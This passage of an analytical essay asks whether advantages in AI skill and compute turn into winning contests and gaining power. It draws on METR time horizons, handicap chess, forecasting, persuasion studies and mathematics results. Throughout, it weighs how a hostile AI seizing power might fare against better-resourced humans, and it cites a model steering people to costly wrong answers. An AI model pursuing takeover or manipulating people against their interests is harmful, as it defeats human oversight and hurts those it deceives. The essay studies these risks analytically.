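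The models differ most at high reliability. With GPT-5's 50% horizon, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, and the revised formula gives seven seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the revised formula and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This makes it hard to apply the length formula to work that needs near-perfect reliability.

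### What repeated runs add

A failure rate that falls across a set of tasks doesn't prove that it falls within any one task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. An agent would then complete 27% of hour-long tasks. Squaring that predicts 8% for two-hour tasks, but the true figure is 15%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. The failure rate seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

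*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves cannot settle the matter, however precisely METR measures them, but repeated runs of the same task can help. With a constant failure rate, succeeding at a task twice in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The horizon for two successes should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, and the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of it. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length.

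An analysis of METR's runs, cited by Zhao, found that the horizon for four successes in a row was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task rather than falls, as if mistakes piled up. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports failure rates that accelerate over the steps of a task. Zhao found no statistically clear sign of a falling rate in any model. The evidence for a rising rate was clearest in five leading models from METR's older data. In the newer data, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

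Zhao's result may instead arise because difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people take. Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Telling the two explanations apart would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

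The returns to compute depend on how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose better AI halves the failure rate at every point in a task. If the rate is constant during the task, the horizon doubles. If the rate falls as in Ord's revised model, the horizon grows 3.2-fold, and if it rises as in Zhao's median estimate for the newer data, the horizon grows only 1.6-fold. An exponent of 0.6 for the failure rate then becomes an exponent for the horizon of 1.0 with Ord's falling rate and 0.4 with Zhao's rising rate.

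It may be safer to estimate the exponent for length directly from the growth of time horizons. The formula from Ho and colleagues gave 0.62, but more recent growth has been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If effective compute grows 12-fold to 25-fold a year, the exponent for length is between 0.7 and 0.9, close to but still below the dividing line.

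This estimate is rough because it divides one uncertain growth rate by another. The horizon's growth rate is probably the better known. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons are far less certain. Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

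The trend also describes tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Companies' real tasks are messier than METR's, so an exponent from the benchmark may not apply to them.

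### Recovery and retries

The length formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, but people and AI agents often notice mistakes and fix them. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, only a tenth remain, and it can complete tasks ten times as long. The gain can be larger if extra compute also improves the repairs. Suppose the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired are each inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.6. Task length then grows as compute to the power 1.2, so doubling compute more than doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

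*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* offers some evidence that agents are getting better at recovering from mistakes. In its review of about 60 failed runs by older and newer agents, the newer ones were much better at adapting, while the older ones tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

Retries have a similar effect when someone can check the result of each step. Suppose one agent has a 10% error rate per step and another has 1%. With one try per step, the first has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps, and the second has the same chance at about 69 steps. With two independent tries per step, their error rates fall to 1% and 0.01%, and these task lengths rise to about 69 and 6,900 steps. If both agents retry, the better one can therefore handle tasks 100 times as long as the weaker one can, up from 10 times. But the weaker agent can match the better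 one if only the weaker one retries, which at most doubles the number of tries it makes per step.

On a single task, retries mostly help the weaker model. Suppose one model succeeds 50% of the time and another 20%. After ten independent tries, their chances of at least one success are 99.9% and 89%. The weaker model's disadvantage is then mainly that it needs more tries, five on average compared with two for the stronger model.

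These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but the data show that many are not. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, four tries would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With METR's pattern, and a 50% chance per try on the mixed tasks, four tries would produce at least one success only 65% of the time, and more tries could not raise that above 67%. Zhao cites a broader figure from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

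Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they ran a model several times and took the most common answer. This barely increased the number of steps the model could complete, as one would expect if the same mistakes tend to recur across runs.

Gwern's chess example also depends on the games being independent. Suppose Komodo loses 6% of its games because 6% of opponents have found a line of play that beats it every time. It would lose to those opponents in a match of any length, so its chance of winning a match would stay at 94%.

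### Opponents who adapt, and contests that happen once

The weaker side in a long series also has time to learn. Suppose the better player starts with a 55% chance of winning a game, and the 5-point edge shrinks by a tenth after each game. That player's chance of winning the series peaks at about 58%, when the series is about 11 games long. In a series of 101 games the chance falls to 54%, below the 55% for a single game, because most of the games take place after the edge has almost disappeared. It would be 84% if the edge stayed constant. The one-tenth rate is invented, and the stronger side might instead learn faster and widen the gap. Either way, we can't just multiply today's edge by the square root of the number of future contests unless we know how the edge will change.

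Some contests happen only once. A side with a 67% chance of winning a decisive war still has about a one in three chance of losing it, with no later rounds to even out its luck. If the war consists of many separate battles, an advantage in each battle still accumulates, but the relevant exponent is then the one for a single battle. Nobody has measured such an exponent for AI in any real conflict.

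The outcome also depends on how many wins each side needs. In a series, both sides need a majority, but a defender may have to stop every attack while the attacker has to succeed only once. A defender who stops 94% of attacks would be a heavy favourite in any series, but would have a 52% chance of failing at least once against 12 independent attacks.

Such a defender, like an agent on a long task, must get every step right. The number of attacks it has a 50% chance of withstanding is about 0.69 divided by its failure rate. With an exponent of 0.6, if the attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the defender needs about 46 times the compute to keep the same chance of stopping them all.

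## Evidence on whether winning more often brings power

Elo ratings predict who wins, but not how much the winner gains. The formulas for odds also assume that the rivals start out equal in everything but compute. An AI that tried to seize power would probably start with much less money, equipment and legal authority than its opponents, so its chances would depend partly on how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources.

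### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can even out unequal games with handicaps, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes such games between Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549, and an amateur rated about 1100. In a game without a handicap, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games before the amateur got a draw, and the amateur needed about 30 more games to get a win.

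The amateur avoided big mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), a player whose opponent starts without a queen has 39 points of material to 30, a ratio of 1.3. If the players trade all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, a ratio of 1.5. Equal trades help the side with more material, as they would in any contest that depends on the ratio of resources.

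The amateur concluded that the smarter side isn't guaranteed to win, and that people who caught a hostile AI early might have an advantage much bigger than a queen. But Stockfish was a poor test of this because it looks for the best move against a strong opponent and has had little training in starting without a queen. Some readers expected a program trained to play with a handicap to do far better.

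The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero now has versions trained for odds games, in which the engine starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. These versions steer towards complicated positions and avoid even trades. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of them, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters with the same handicap. Those scores correspond to a lead of 280 rating points for Leela and a deficit of 120 for Komodo, so the special training may have been worth about 400 points. This estimate is rough because the opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

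The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap bots, reported the bots' later games against some of the world's best players in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The next table combines these with a tournament and a prize challenge from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and an hour or more in classical chess.

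| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | Blitz | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

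Xiong was the only player to beat the bot in the prize challenge, after losing more often than winning on the first day.

More time to think helps human players a great deal. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster Awonder Liang played Leela, which started without a knight. He lost six of the ten fastest games and won none, but in the four slower games he won one and drew three. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when Leela plays without a rook, strong humans perform about 600 Elo points better in classical games than in blitz. Leela moved at blitz speed even in the classical games, so the humans did nearly all the extra thinking. Over 60 moves, the classical limit allows about 24 times as long as the blitz limit, so the gain is roughly 130 points per doubling of time. A doubling of training compute adds about as much in Hex, although the chess estimate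 compares different groups of players.

The Jerusalem games also show that Leela's small gains per move added up to more than its missing rook. Leela created complications and won back its disadvantage a little at a time, until one serious error made the game close. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97% on a standard measure that compares each move with an engine's choice, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

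### How many rating points a piece offsets

We can measure a piece's value in rating points by taking the rating of a human who would score 50% against the handicapped engine and subtracting it from the engine's normal rating. Leela Chess Zero's estimate after Jerusalem was that, in classical chess, a human rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. The table uses 3550 as the normal rating for both Leela and Stockfish. The Komodo row comes from Kaufman's *Some handicap results and conclusions*, which uses a rating of 3400.

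| Handicap | Engine and conditions | Break-even human | Points offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Komodo, before special training | 1940 | 1,460 |
| Knight | Leela, classical | 2600 | 950 |
| Rook | Stockfish 14, against the amateur | 1700 | 1,850 |
| Rook | Leela, classical | 2400 | 1,150 |
| Rook | Leela, blitz | 2900 | 650 |
| Queen | Stockfish 14, against the amateur | 700 | 2,850 |

These figures could easily be wrong by 200 points, since nobody can place top engines precisely on the human scale. But engines trained to play without a piece lose far less rating than engines that aren't, and the gap is larger than that possible error, at about 500 points for a knight and 700 for a rook. An Elo rating from ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to how an engine will do when it starts at a disadvantage.

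Making up for a missing piece with compute alone takes a lot of compute. At the historical chess rate of 73 Elo points per doubling, the 950 points for Leela's missing knight equal 13 doublings, or about 8,000 times the compute. When Kaufman had Komodo play itself with one side missing a pawn, that side lost 390 points, which still equals about 40 times the compute. By this measure the sceptics have a good case, because a rival with modest extra resources can cancel a huge lead in compute.

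The value of a piece also depends on the players' skill. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes Kaufman's estimates that a knight offsets about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 points between players rated 2400 and 1800, and perhaps 50 points between eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight hardly matters. Similarly, a government with far more resources than a hostile AI would have to use them competently.

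Nobody knows what the equivalent of a knight would be in a conflict with an AI. The amateur points out that outside chess, secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, while an AI that still needed people to run its power stations might start much worse off than a chess player missing a queen. A chess player can't buy back a lost piece, whereas an AI could earn money and acquire more computers. That makes its first few contests especially important, as in the earlier calculation about a player with little money who may go broke before an edge builds up.

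### Forecasting and persuasion

More skill is worth less when the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people are already near that limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, either at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

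Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasters often measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. No amount of compute can reduce the average error below 0.21, because the remaining error is due to chance.

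The Forecasting Research Institute tested this kind of skill in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). It used an error score on which always answering 50% gives 0.25. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model in the comparison, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A straight-line projection had the models matching the superforecasters in late 2026. That would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't do clearly better than people. The projection can't show whether progress will slow near the human level, because it assumes a constant rate of improvement.

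But even when accuracy can improve only a little, the improvement can still be worth a lot. Suppose the perfect forecaster can bet at prices set by the one who says 60%, and stakes a quarter of its money each time. A win adds 16.7% to its money and a loss takes away 25%. After 100 such bets with 70 wins, it has nearly nine times what it started with, although its average error was only 0.01 lower. In practice, the prices would move as it bet, and there may not be 100 suitable elections. The gain depends on how often a forecaster can use a small edge, which the error score doesn't measure.

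The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more answers than human persuaders who could earn a bonus, even when it steered people towards wrong answers, which cost them money. This is fairly close to persuading people against their own interests, though the stakes were small and the humans were not professional persuaders.

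In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how compute affects persuasion, using 19 models and about 77,000 participants. Models trained with ten times more compute moved people's political attitudes by only about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, raising its effect by up to 51%. This fits the idea of a shallow slope, but a model no better than a good canvasser could still bring a lot of influence to whoever runs it, because it can hold millions of conversations at once, far more than a campaign's best canvassers could.

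### Open problems in mathematics

Some tasks bring no reward until they are finished. Half a proof may contain a useful idea, but it doesn't settle the problem. People have also already solved the problems that were easy for them, so a system slightly worse than the best mathematicians might solve almost none of the open ones, even if it could solve nearly every problem in a textbook.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it was given.

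A simple model shows how such a number could arise from steady progress. In this model, the difficulties of the 4,000 problems follow a bell curve, and an AI solves every problem below its level of ability. Ability rises in equal steps of half a standard deviation of the difficulties. Setting the fifth step to match OpenAI's result determines the results at the other steps.

| Step in ability | Problems solved | New at this step |
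|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 140 | 100 |
| 5 | 372 | 232 |
| 6 | 820 | 448 |
| 7 | 1,490 | 670 |

The number of solved problems barely rises for two steps and then grows by hundreds, although ability rises by the same amount at each step. If each step took the same number of doublings of compute, every step in the table would add more solved problems than the one before. These gains would start to shrink only after the AI had solved about half of the 4,000 problems, as the remaining ones got rarer and harder.

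The step sizes are invented, and OpenAI's figure includes partial progress, so the table illustrates a mechanism rather than measures it. One day's release also can't show how suddenly the ability appeared, because a company can save up results and publish them together. The release does show that a low success rate can produce many results when there are thousands of problems to try and each attempt takes few resources.

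How much power a result brings depends partly on whether rivals can use it too. A published proof is available to everyone, including the prover's rivals. A company that passed a similar threshold in weapons or chip design could keep the result secret, and even a short lead might then be worth a lot.

### Markets, bargaining and software flaws

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in talent can bring large differences in income. One reason is that several mediocre performers don't add up to one excellent performer. Most patients would pay much more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than others. The other reason is that technology lets one person serve a huge market. A singer puts the same effort into a recording whether a thousand people or a million buy it.

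Repeated comparisons can similarly turn a modest edge into nearly the whole market. Suppose one company's AI does better than its rival's on 60% of tasks, and the two cost the same. If each customer tries both on one task and picks the winner, the better AI gets 60% of the customers. If each customer compares them on 101 tasks and picks the one that wins more often, the better AI gets 98%.

AI is less winner-take-all than recorded music because serving each additional user takes compute. The best model may be too expensive for many customers or lack the capacity to serve them, and a cheaper one may be good enough for their tasks. Those tasks also vary, so the same model won't be best for every customer. For these reasons, several AI companies can survive with models of unequal quality.

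The better side usually has less to gain in bargaining. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate purchases on behalf of buyers and sellers. The models got significantly different results for the people they represented, and some made costly mistakes, such as overspending a budget. But the most either side can gain is the difference between the lowest price the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. If those prices are 80 and 100 dollars, even a perfect negotiator can gain no more than 20 dollars, since the other side would otherwise walk away. An agent that negotiated this well in every purchase could still save its owner a lot over a lifetime.

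Software security may come closer to winner-take-most, because an attacker who can use a flaw before anyone fixes it may gain control of a whole system. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

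That distinction limits the value of the jump, because a model can exploit only flaws that someone has found. If it finds no new ones, it might learn to exploit twice as many as before, but never more than the number already known. The value of the lead also depends on how fast defenders repair their systems. A seven-month lead matters more against a defender who needs a year to install a fix than against one who needs a week. Anthropic gave defenders the model first, so part of the initial benefit went to them.

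### The world is not a chess game

In the Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues more generally that board games are a poor guide to most other work, as one of Felten's readers also thought. Extra compute always helps in chess, he says, but most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge, which comes from experiments, customers and experience. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb, and Lee doubts that anyone could have skipped those trials by thinking harder.

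Lee also argues that knowledge keeps power spread out. Compute can serve any purpose, but knowledge of one field may not help in another, as knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies would therefore have the best AI for rockets, and armies the best AI for weapons, and neither would share its knowledge with a hostile AI. Lee accepts that if intelligence were mostly a matter of compute, the smartest AI could earn the most money, buy more chips and become smarter still, which points to a winner-take-all contest.

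The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was criticising, replied that a smarter designer can choose designs that need less testing. This seems right, but the designer would still need to do some testing. If better judgement had let Edison rule out nine tenths of the materials in advance, he would still have had to test the other 160. Slow experiments therefore limit how much a large advantage in skill is worth.

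One reader objected that chess is not so different from the real world. Chess programs can't calculate to the end of the game either, so they rely on learned rules of thumb. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a very high level at StarCraft, a computer game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. AlphaStar's result weakens the claim that hidden information stops AI from overtaking people, but StarCraft allows unlimited practice, unlike wars and product launches.

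Lee's argument fits forecasting, where missing information sets a limit that compute can't remove. It also fits the handicap games if private knowledge is like extra pieces held by companies and armies, though Leela's results suggest that these pieces protect their owners less than one might expect. It fails for mathematics. Lee suspected that AI would level off around the human level on many tasks once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, but OpenAI's model went past that frontier on hundreds of problems. However, mathematics is much like chess, since a proof requires no experiments and a computer can check it.

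Lee's view of markets is only partly convincing. Developers train a single model on both French literature and rocketry, so knowledge of different subjects doesn't have to produce different winners. Private data might still produce them.

### What the abilities of chief executives show

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that the world is too unpredictable for extra information-processing ability to help much with long-term plans. If it did help, people with exceptional cognitive ability should have a clear advantage as leaders, but the figures they cite put chief executives only about one standard deviation above the average person in that ability. They also expect people to have AI tools for short-term tasks, which would leave a hostile AI with only a small advantage from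 better long-term planning.

Critics replied that the range of human ability is too narrow a basis for conclusions about an AI far outside it. Barak and Edelman agreed that they couldn't rule out a change at some much higher level, but saw no evidence for one.

The figure for chief executives also supports their argument less than it seems to. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, and each additional standard deviation multiplies a person's chance of becoming a chief executive by the same factor. If chief executives average one standard deviation above the population mean, that factor is e, or about 2.7. Someone four standard deviations above the mean would then be about 55 times as likely to get the job as someone of average ability. But people at or above that level are so rare that they would still make up only about one in 700 chief executives.

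So a modest average is compatible with a steady advantage that never levels off. A factor of 2.7 per standard deviation is about 174 Elo points. If ten times the effective compute adds roughly one standard deviation, as Redwood Research guessed, the compute exponent would be about 0.43, which is far above zero but well below the dividing line of 1.

This calculation means that the chief executives' average can't show that returns to ability run out. But able people may become chief executives because of their education or family, and getting the job is different from doing it well. The factor also may not stay at 2.7 beyond the human range.

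Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest where chance limits everyone, as in forecasting distant events. It hardly applies to open mathematics problems, which have definite answers that don't change while someone works on them. In a conflict over resources, their point about AI tools matters more than their point about chief executives. If governments and companies can use AI nearly as good as the hostile AI, the gap in skill will be small, and they will still have more resources.
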